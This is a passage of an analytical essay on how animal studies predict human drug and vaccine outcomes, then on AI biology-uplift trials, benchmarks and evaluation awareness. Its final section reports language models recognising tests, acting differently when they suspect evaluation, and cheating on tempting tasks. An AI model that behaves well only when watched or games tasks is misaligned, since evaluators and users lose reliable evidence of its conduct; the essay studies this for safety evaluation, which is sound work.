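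SIGA proposed keeping mpox on the label with an instruction to start treatment within five days of the first symptoms. The European Medicines Agency's committee agreed that late treatment was a plausible reason for the failure, but in March 2026 it recommended removing mpox, writing that the macaque data "cannot be a substitute for demonstrated clinical efficacy in RCTs" (randomised controlled trials). The macaques were injected with the virus into a vein on a known day, whereas people usually catch it through skin or mucous membranes and often cannot say when. Early symptoms resemble those of influenza or malaria, and the usual test requires a sample from a lesion. The committee's outside experts added that in people, unlike in animals, the amount of virus in the blood is not clearly linked to the number or severity of lesions.

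The committee was right, even if SIGA's explanation is correct. The monkey studies supported the claim that tecovirimat works when treatment starts early. The 2022 authorisation made the broader claim that it would help people diagnosed with mpox, and advised only that they start as soon as possible. That broader claim failed. Early treatment may well work, but nobody has tested it properly in people, and it would help few patients until doctors can diagnose mpox sooner.

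### Keeping smallpox while dropping mpox

The same committee kept the smallpox indication, reasoning that smallpox takes a different course, that no trial had shown the drug failing against it, and that trials remain impossible. It also expected doctors to diagnose and treat smallpox quickly in an outbreak, as in the animal studies, and noted that few or no other treatments exist.

Jason Zucker, who co-led STOMP, rejects this reasoning. In CUIMC News' *An Antiviral Drug for Smallpox Didn’t Help Patients with Mpox. What’s Next?*, he says the viruses are so similar that, after the mpox result, "we have no reason to think it would work for smallpox". His objection is stronger because the monkeys in the main studies were infected with monkeypox virus. The committee still uses that evidence to predict the drug's effect on smallpox, even though it failed to predict the drug's effect on mpox in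 people.

The committee defends the model by arguing that a good model must resemble the disease but need not use the same virus. Most people with mpox recover, but the monkeys had an overwhelming infection that usually killed them, as smallpox often killed people. The drug prevented deaths in those monkeys even after lesions had appeared. The clade II trials could not have detected such an effect because too few patients die. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* (Sofos, Pana and Drikakis, 2026) reports that European surveillance recorded ten deaths among 22,662 clade II cases. At that rate, a trial the size of STOMP would have about 0.15 deaths on average.

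The committee's rule for making decisions is consistent. Trial results override animal evidence where trials exist, and animal evidence counts where trials cannot be run. But the committee went too far in saying that the mpox results have no direct relevance to smallpox. The trials cannot show whether the drug failed because patients started it late or because it works less well in people than in monkeys. Only the second explanation would weaken the smallpox prediction.

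Suppose someone was 80% sure beforehand that the drug works in people who start early enough. Suppose also that these late-treatment trials had a 60% chance of failing if that belief is true and a 95% chance if it is false. After the trials failed, that person should be about 72% sure. The trials justify somewhat less confidence in the smallpox use, but not Zucker's conclusion that there is no reason left to expect it to work.

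The committee applied one mpox finding to smallpox. Some mpox patients, most of whom had severely weakened immune systems, had developed resistant virus during long treatment. The committee added this to the general product information because VP37 is nearly the same in all these viruses. That similarity also makes the mpox efficacy results relevant to smallpox.

Keeping the smallpox indication still seems the better choice. The drug is well tolerated, and withdrawing it could leave doctors with few treatments in a smallpox outbreak. Prescribing it for mpox has no demonstrated benefit and could encourage resistance.

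### An Ebola vaccine that worked as it had in monkeys

The Ebola vaccine rVSV-ZEBOV uses a harmless carrier virus to expose the immune system to a protein from the surface of Ebola virus. One dose completely protected monkeys that received it 7 to 31 days before infection, but only partly protected those that received it between three days before infection and one day after.

*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of the vaccine during the West African epidemic. Whenever doctors confirmed a new case, a team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. The researchers randomly assigned each of these groups, called rings, to be vaccinated immediately or after 21 days. They counted only cases that began at least ten days after assignment, because people who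 fell ill earlier could have been infected before the vaccine had time to work.

None of the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately developed Ebola during the period counted in the analysis, compared with 16 of the 3,096 eligible people in the rings where vaccination was delayed. The estimated efficacy was 100% (95% confidence interval 68.9% to 100%).

The 16 cases are weaker evidence than 16 independent infections would be, because people in the same ring infect each other. The cases occurred in seven of the 47 delayed rings and none of the 51 immediate ones. If the vaccine did nothing, the chance that all seven affected rings would be in the delayed group is about 1 in 220. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because it compared people who had accepted vaccination with everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including people who refused. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the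 prediction from monkeys was right.

The ten-day rule made the human test resemble the successful monkey experiments, in which the vaccine had at least a week to work. If the researchers had counted cases from the first day, they would have included many people who were already infected, and the vaccine would have looked less effective. Tecovirimat's test was closer to this less favourable kind.

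### Four Ebola drugs that monkeys could not rank

Four Ebola drugs had also protected infected monkeys. The PALM trial compared them in the Democratic Republic of Congo between November 2018 and August 2019, randomly assigning each of 681 patients to one of the four. ZMapp, mAb114 and REGN-EB3 consist of antibodies that attach to the virus, while remdesivir blocks the enzyme that copies its genes. *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection* reports the death rates at 28 days.

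| Drug | Deaths, all patients | Deaths, patients with high viral load |
|---|---|---|
| REGN-EB3 | 34% | 64% |
| mAb114 | 35% | 70% |
| ZMapp | 50% | 85% |
| Remdesivir | 53% | 85% |

Giving REGN-EB3 instead of ZMapp would save about one more life for every six patients. The safety board stopped the comparison early and recommended that all new patients receive one of the two better drugs.

The trial had no untreated group, so its result doesn't prove that ZMapp and remdesivir are useless. *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* explains that ZMapp served as the comparison because of an earlier trial. *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, which pooled the randomised trials, found it very uncertain whether ZMapp reduces deaths compared with standard care. About 67% of patients in the whole outbreak died, but they may have differed from trial patients in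 how sick they were and how soon they reached a treatment centre.

Timing mattered in this trial too. Patients joined an average of 5.5 days after symptoms began, according to NEJM. *Filovirus Neutralising Antibodies* reports that each day of delay raised the risk of death by about 11%. If that increase compounds, four extra days of delay multiply the risk by about one and a half. Among patients with less virus in their blood, 91% survived on REGN-EB3 and 89% on mAb114, according to *The development of broad-spectrum antiviral medical countermeasures to treat viral hemorrhagic fevers*.

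But delay can't explain why the four drugs performed differently, because random assignment gave each drug a similar mix of early and late patients. The type of drug can't explain it either, because ZMapp is an antibody treatment like mAb114 and REGN-EB3, which did better. One possible reason, which the trial did not test, is that patients received mAb114 and REGN-EB3 in a single infusion but needed several infusions of ZMapp or remdesivir. Very sick patients may have died before completing the longer treatments.

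The monkey studies were also too small to rank good drugs. If all six monkeys in a treated group survive, the true survival rate could still be anywhere above 61%, at 95% confidence. Reliably telling a drug with 66% survival from one with 50% takes about 145 subjects per group, more than twice the number of animals in Russo and colleagues' entire study. A test that all the candidates pass can show that each has some effect, but it gives little evidence about which is best. The same is true of an AI evaluation on which every model scores near the maximum.

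### Why matching exposure works for antibiotics

The FDA approved the antibiotic levofloxacin for plague in 2012, under the Animal Rule, after a study in monkeys that had inhaled the bacterium. Inferring from monkeys to people takes unusually few steps here, because the drug acts on the bacterium, which is the same in both.

Laboratories measure how much antibiotic it takes to stop a bacterium growing in a dish, known as the minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC. For levofloxacin and related drugs, success depends mainly on total exposure over a day divided by the MIC. Total exposure is the area under the curve of blood concentration against time, or AUC:

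AUC = (*F* × dose) / *CL*

Here *F* is the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream and *CL* is clearance, the volume of blood the body clears of the drug per unit of time. An animal that clears the drug twice as fast needs twice the dose for the same AUC.

Suppose infected monkeys survive when the AUC over a day is at least 120 times the MIC, and the MIC for plague is 0.05 mg per litre. People then need an AUC of at least 6 mg·h per litre. If the usual human dose keeps the drug at an average of 2 mg per litre of blood, the AUC over 24 hours is 48 mg·h per litre, eight times what they need. Researchers can measure all the human quantities in this calculation in healthy volunteers, without giving anyone plague.

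Most differences between species affect how the body absorbs and removes the drug, and this method measures those directly. Doctors had also used levofloxacin against other bacterial infections for years before 2012, so they knew that these concentrations cure those infections in people. We still have to assume that the drug reaches plague bacteria in human lungs as well as it does in monkey lungs, and that patients start treatment in time. No one has run a placebo-controlled trial of levofloxacin in people with plague, and no one is likely to, because untreated plague of the lungs is almost always fatal. So this bridge is well supported at each step but has not had the kind of final check that tecovirimat and the Ebola products received.

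Tecovirimat also acts on the microbe, and its developers also matched exposure, yet it failed in the mpox trials. The likely difference is what makes the patient ill at the time of treatment. A person with untreated plague is ill because bacteria are multiplying, so stopping them helps. Someone with week-old mpox lesions may mostly be waiting for damaged skin to heal. The European committee's experts cited a mouse study in which tecovirimat had no effect on established lesions, probably because the immune response was causing them by then. Matching exposure can therefore show that enough of the drug reaches the microbe, but not that attacking the microbe will still help.

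### The features that separate success from failure

These cases suggest four features of a reliable bridge. The mechanism should be the same in animals and people. Researchers should be able to measure, in both, an intermediate effect that links the treatment to the benefit. The timing of treatment and the outcome measured should match how people will use the product. Some earlier human evidence should support part of the prediction.

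The table scores each case on these features. It includes TGN1412, the antibody from the Northwick Park trial, as a case in which the mechanism differed between animals and people.

| Case | Shared mechanism | Measurable intermediate | Matched timing and outcome | Earlier human evidence | Result in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola vaccine | Yes | Immune response | Yes | Immune response and safety | Strong protection |
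| mAb114, REGN-EB3 | Yes | Virus in blood | Outcome only | None on survival | About 35% died |
| ZMapp, remdesivir | Yes | Virus in blood | Outcome only | Inconclusive for ZMapp | About half died |
| Tecovirimat for mpox | Yes | Drug level only | No | Drug levels and safety | No benefit shown |
| Levofloxacin for plague | Yes | Exposure relative to MIC | Mostly | Cures of other infections | No controlled trial |
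| TGN1412 | No | Binding to the receptor | No | None | Six volunteers badly hurt |

A shared mechanism looks necessary but is clearly not enough, since tecovirimat attacks the same viral protein in macaques and people yet failed in people. Matching the timing and outcome between the animal studies and human use has the best support from these cases. The Ebola vaccine, which worked, had this match, and tecovirimat did not.

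The intermediate has to predict the benefit, not just be easy to measure. TGN1412 bound equally well to monkey and human cells, and tecovirimat reached its target concentration in patients, but neither measurement predicted the outcome in people. The antibody levels used for BioThrax are a better intermediate because they predicted survival, at least in animals.

The case for requiring earlier human evidence is the weakest, because the Ebola vaccine succeeded without any prior evidence that it prevented disease in people. Asking for such evidence is still sensible, because a drug that already cures pneumonia has passed several tests that a completely new drug might fail.

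The list also scores the two better Ebola drugs almost the same as the two worse ones. It may help a regulator spot a prediction that is likely to fail, but it can't identify the best of several plausible treatments.

Of these features, AI developers could most easily adopt matched timing and outcome. In a study of weapons uplift, this would mean recruiting people with the skills of likely attackers and measuring whether they get past the steps that usually stop such attackers.

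### How little six rows can prove, and how to test the list

The cases in the table can't establish the four features on their own, because there are only six, one has no trial result, and anyone choosing the features already knows how each case turned out. If there were three successes and three failures, a feature assigned by coin toss would have a 1 in 64 chance of being present in every success and absent from every failure. Someone who considered 20 such features would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one that fitted perfectly by luck. The four features are also supported by reasons other than their fit to the cases, which gives some protection against this kind of coincidence.

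The cases aren't a fair sample either. They are well known because the outcome was dramatic or an outbreak happened to allow a trial. Most products approved under the Animal Rule have never had such a test.

One good test would be to give tecovirimat to people who have just been exposed to mpox, before they have symptoms. The macaque results predict a clear benefit. If the drug failed, late treatment could no longer explain the result, and confidence in the smallpox indication should fall substantially. The European committee's experts thought this kind of trial more feasible than one of early treatment, and suggested recruiting household contacts in Africa and sexual contacts at clinics in Europe. It would still be large, with about 900 people needed in each group if 5% of untreated contacts fell ill and the drug halved that rate. It might also compete with efforts to vaccinate the same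 contacts. The experts advised against deliberately infecting volunteers because there is no effective treatment to rescue them.

Doctors missed an earlier chance to test tecovirimat against a control group when more than 7,000 Americans received it for mpox through an access programme that had none. If a tenth of them had joined a randomised trial, that trial would have been larger than any of the four that took place. For products already in stockpiles, researchers could get trial plans approved before the next outbreak, with a written prediction of who should benefit, how soon they must start treatment and what should improve.

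Researchers could also test the list on old data without waiting for an outbreak. They could take about 100 antibiotics, antivirals and vaccines whose effects in people are known and give reviewers only the animal evidence, with product names removed. The reviewers would score each product on the four features and predict whether it worked in people. If high-scoring products did no better than low-scoring ones, regulators should stop using the list.

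## Whether harmless tasks predict dangerous help

In mid-2025, two studies used harmless tasks to measure how much language models help novices with biology. Both offered mostly the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the study done on computers, novices with models were more than three times as accurate as novices without them. In the laboratory study, novices with models completed the main tasks no more often than those without. A developer could have reached opposite conclusions about these models depending on which study's tasks it used.

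### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on problems from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants with no scientific training answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using models for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. The most involved tasks took up to 13 hours.

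Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' chance of success divided by their chance of failure. Accuracy itself was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices averaged 0.277 with models and 0.051 without. Experts scored 0.222 on the same test, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

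Other results suggest that novices would have trouble turning this help into laboratory work. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492 alone, while novices using them scored 0.253, about half as much. The novices were also overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, and in a laboratory a wrong answer can waste a week of work.

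Models gave no benefit on one benchmark, a long virology exercise on which novices scored 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. The researchers had given every participant the published paper behind the exercise, and they suspect that this removed the models' advantage. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes the result less reliable. If their explanation is right, models help most when good instructions are hard to find.

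### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters. Everyone had a well-equipped laboratory, a set of goals and four hours of training in using language models, but nobody told them how to reach the goals. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each one came from.

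The study used five tasks, all with harmless materials. Three of them, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, formed a core series that stands in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many people completed all three.

| Task | Completed, internet only (of 76) | Completed, with models (of 77) | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
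| Core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but most of them favour the group with models. People with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step in all but one case.

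The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which assumes that the effects on different tasks are related and allows for differences in skill between people. It estimates that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that they help at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it relies heavily on the assumption that the tasks are related. For the core sequence, it gives an estimate of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79.

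Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

### Why "no significant difference" did not show safety

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Only nine people finished the core sequence. They calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

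If models had doubled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about 64% of the time. If they were useless, it would have found no significant difference at least 95% of the time. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand, and who learned only that the difference was not significant, should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40%. That is about as weak as the reassurance from an animal test that finds no harm from a drug.

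The interval, which is more informative than the verdict, runs from a large reduction in completions to more than a doubling. In absolute terms, models might have raised the completion rate by as much as 6.9 percentage points, or 69 extra successes per 1,000 novices who try.

The trial does rule out a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that uplift studies should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. Detecting an increase that large from a starting rate of 6.6% takes about 50 people per group, so Active Site had enough participants. A trial would need about 440 per group to have the same chance of detecting a twofold increase. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is suitably modest, claiming only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

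Whether a doubling matters depends on how lab success relates to real harm, which nobody has measured. The nearest substitute is a survey of 77 people by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It asked for the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial results. The median rose to 0.7% when respondents were asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, so they thought a fivefold uplift in the lab would roughly double the risk. These are opinions, and the same people had overestimated the models' help in the trial, with a median forecast of 27% success. But even an extra tenth of a percentage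 point of risk, for an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, comes to 100 expected deaths.

### The uplift ratio when almost nobody succeeds

The uplift ratio, *U*, is performance with the model divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means that the model makes no difference. Because the ratio has no units, researchers can compare uplift in test scores with uplift in completion rates. But it becomes very unstable when performance without the model is low. In the laboratory trial, the ratio was 0.79. If two more people had finished with models and two fewer without, it would have been almost 2.

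When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked, and they would scrutinise such a model most closely. That is right in principle, since this is the outcome people fear most, but in a real trial an infinite ratio may be luck. If 0.5% of novices succeed whether or not they have a model, a trial as large as Active Site's still has about a 22% chance that at least one person succeeds with the model and nobody does without it.

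An easy task, by contrast, limits how high the ratio can go. Novices without models scored 0.582 on the virology exercise where everyone had the paper, so even a perfect score with models would have given a ratio of only 1.7. The ratio therefore depends partly on how hard the researchers made the task for the control group.

The ratio also varies between studies of the same model. Anthropic has measured how much its models help people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues list the company's published results, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 in one report and a non-significant 1.5 in a later one. A policy with a limit of 2 would have restricted the model after the first result but not after the second. Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by publishing the ratio together with both success rates and the interval around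 their difference.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The usual explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, the result should still hold for better models, since better advice does not improve that skill, but if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, the result will no longer hold once the advice improves.

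Hong and colleagues had noticed that models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND examined this more closely, using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the DNA task. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. The other 31 of the 60 could not have succeeded however skilled they were. Most of the failures had seemed to happen at the bench, because the original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials and only 12 succeeded. But many of those 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right.

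Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 12 of all 56 people (21%). The higher figure may be too high an estimate for everyone, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say that hands-on success "could be as high as" 41%. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

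As a rough calculation, suppose a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the people who had only the internet. If completions of the core sequence had risen in proportion, about eight people would have finished it instead of four. That is 11%, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, an uplift ratio of about 1.6. A newer model might do better still by helping with the other tasks or by helping the 17 people who never requested materials.

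A trial of the same size would detect a true difference between 11% and 6.6% at most about a quarter of the time. Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment with much better models and again find no significant difference.

Manual skill may still matter, since 17 of the 29 people in the reanalysis who had a workable plan failed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people group together skills of very different difficulty. By their estimates, a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the people without models grew cells, a task that experts often assume needs a teacher. If they are right, the implication for AI is worrying, because the difficult part is mostly judgement, which a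 model can put into words, and people can quickly learn the manual skills that a model can't supply.

### How quickly a result ages

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes in an essay for METR (2026) that developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. The reanalysis came out more than 14 months after the last session.

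The laboratory part of Active Site's trial alone lasted eight weeks, and setting it up took four people more than a year. Developers don't wait that long to release a model. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

Righetti therefore proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known biology benchmark. Most of that cost was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. He thinks the main shortage is people who can run such trials well.

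If each trial took as long to publish as this one did, the newest published result would always concern models between six months and a year old. Righetti accepts this delay for models on a company's own servers, where the company can tighten safeguards if a trial reveals a danger. He says the plan fails when a release can't be reversed, which would include models with published weights. He also wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them, because the filters take months to build.

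### Filling the gap with benchmark scores

Between trials, developers need some way to estimate the uplift of a new model. The method that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, predicting it from benchmark scores, uses an equation of the form

*U* ≈ *β*<sub>1</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*B*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>*n*</sub>*B*<sub>*n*</sub>

where each *B* is a model's score on a benchmark and each *β* is a weight estimated from past trials. (The equation also needs a constant, since a model that scores zero on everything should have a predicted ratio of 1, not 0.)

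With so few past trials, even a good fit would be weak evidence that the equation can predict uplift. An equation with two benchmarks and a constant, for example, could match almost any three trials exactly. The 2025 results also show that the weights for one kind of uplift would not work for another, because the same models, with the same benchmark scores, gave a large uplift on computer tasks and little or none in the laboratory. An equation for laboratory uplift needs many laboratory trials, but Hong and colleagues know of only one large one with published results, Active Site's.

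Benchmarks also stop measuring improvement when scores get close to the maximum. By early 2025, o3 was beating 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to Righetti. In mid-2026, SecureBio found GPT-5.6 Sol highly capable on all its biology benchmarks (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). That November, it saw mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra but no distinct jump. A flat score could mean that models have stopped getting more useful to a novice, or only that the benchmark no longer measures the differences between them.

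Developers have responded partly by making harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for the High and Critical levels of biological capability, plus some for information only. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) picks out several that were new to him. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 experiments by seven academics, which it can't have memorised because they are unpublished. In another, it invents methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. Sequitur Research tested whether the model could carry out weeks of work on harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory without human guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on that test would be worrying. Two pandemic experts also tried to get new threat ideas from a version without safeguards and judged it weak at producing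 them.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological evaluations, including tests of knowledge, troubleshooting, and predictions about proteins. Like Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, these mostly measure what the model can do by itself. None measures what a novice can do in a laboratory with the model's help, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the models alone.

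### Two readings of the same results

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two 2025 studies. The odds ratio was 4.16 at the computer and 0.78 for the core sequence in the laboratory. On a log scale, the difference is about 2.3 times its standard error.

Benchmarks may overstate the danger. Batalis's *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that finding errors somebody has added to a published protocol is different from working out why a real experiment failed. Some newer tests, built to resemble real work more closely, support her. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, although they interpreted earlier experiments well. That score probably understates their ability somewhat, because the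 criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, and another choice may sometimes have been as good. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks with raw data, makes a similar point about older benchmarks, noting that charts selected for published papers leave out much of the ambiguity of everyday work.

The other reading is that benchmarks give early warning, while trials are out of date by the time they are published. On this view, the 2025 result was true of the 2025 models, and the reanalysis explains why it should not reassure anyone about their successors. This reading also has a weakness, because the evidence that 2026 models give better advice comes from checking the advice, which is again a computer-based test. Nobody has shown that novices who receive the advice succeed more often. Still, the argument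 is much more specific than a general appeal to rising scores, because it is based on mistakes that stopped real people, several of which newer models reportedly avoid.

The two readings are compatible. Benchmarks may have exaggerated the help that models gave in 2025, and that help may have grown a great deal since. The readings differ on how much a given improvement in benchmark scores changes results in the laboratory, which one trial at one date can't show.

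Both also leave out that good instructions should be harder to find for a weapon than for a harmless task. Routine laboratory work has plenty of public tutorials, so the control group in Active Site's trial already had good help. If the virology exercise is a guide, models would have more to add where good instructions are scarce, and the trial would understate their uplift. But the trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. That makes the absolute success rates too high, though its effect on the ratio is unclear.

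### Trials that could decide between them

The most direct test is to repeat Active Site's trial with current models. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey, who answered long before the reanalysis, expected 7% of people with access to models to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat. The calculation from the reanalysis gives about 11%. Researchers should register predictions like these in advance, including one from benchmark scores, so that the trial tests the prediction method as well as the model. They should also give one group the 2025 models if those are still available. Otherwise a higher success rate might only mean that the new participants were better at using AI.

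The researchers could avoid recruiting 440 people per group by using progress through the steps as their main outcome. This measure uses information from everyone who gets partway, and the first trial showed the clearest signs of help on it. They could also add harmless tasks for which public instructions are poor. A much larger uplift on those tasks would suggest that trials with well-documented tasks understate the danger. It would also be a reason to include the quality of public instructions in the similarity scores of Vaccaro and colleagues.

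A further group could receive correct written advice from human experts, who would answer questions but do none of the physical work. Its success rate would estimate the most that good advice alone can do for a novice in eight weeks. If the group did little better than people with only the internet, the main barrier would be manual skill, and benchmark scores could keep rising without much effect on what novices achieve. If half the group finished, the main barrier would be lack of good advice, and developers should expect uplift to grow as their models approach expert quality. Unlike a measurement of one model, this result would stay useful as new models are released, until machines could do the physical work. The simulated laboratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra was an early attempt to find out how close that is.

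## Whether a model under test behaves like the model in use

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help. Developers also need to know what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it cheats on a task or breaks into a computer unrelated to its instructions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Investigating models for misalignment* that an alignment evaluation, unlike a capability evaluation, has to determine whether the model will actually misbehave.

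In a test of tendency, a language model can notice that a company looks invented or that a password is suspiciously easy to find, conclude that it is being tested, and act differently. Animal tests don't have this problem, since a macaque's recovery from monkeypox doesn't depend on whether it knows it is in an experiment. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model's awareness of being tested can bias the result in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

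### How well models recognise a test

Li and colleagues collected 746 records of models, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. They scored each record from 0 to 1 by the share of answers that called it a test. They calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. The 12 models ranged from 76% to 89%, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

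These figures show what models can recognise when asked, and they depend on how researchers ask. Questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another. Scores also depended on the style of the records. Real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41 and those written by a Gemini model averaged 0.60, so a careless choice of records could change which model looks most aware.

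Even without being asked, recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model could consider this possibility without believing it or behaving differently.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the suspicion to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation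 awareness*. Cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This omission is serious because a developer who knows only that 43% of the transcripts are affected can't correct for the effect.

### How far suspicion could distort a result

Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction *d* of tests and, wrongly, in a fraction *f* of real uses. Suppose also that it misbehaves at a rate *m* when it suspects nothing and never when it is suspicious. Testers will then see misbehaviour at a rate of *m*(1 − *d*), while users will experience it at a rate of *m*(1 − *f*). The test understates the problem by a factor of

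(1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

If *d* is 80% and *f* is 20%, the factor is 4. After 299 trials without misbehaviour, testers could put the rate under test below 1%, but the rate in use could be as high as 4%. If *d* rises to 96%, the factor is 20 and the rate in use could be as high as 20%. At 99.9% the factor is 800, and the same test results put no useful limit on the rate in use. Running enough trials will still expose a model that is merely good at recognising tests, but not one that is nearly perfect at it.

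The factor also depends on *f*, which testers seldom report. If a model suspects a test in 96% of evaluations and 90% of real conversations, the test would be wrong by a factor of only 2.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares these two settings for a language model called Beam. Except in a test of jailbreak resistance, Beam mentioned being tested about as often in its safety evaluations as in real use. The report rightly warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

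It is extreme to assume that a model's suspicion of being tested stops all misbehaviour, so it is better to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%.

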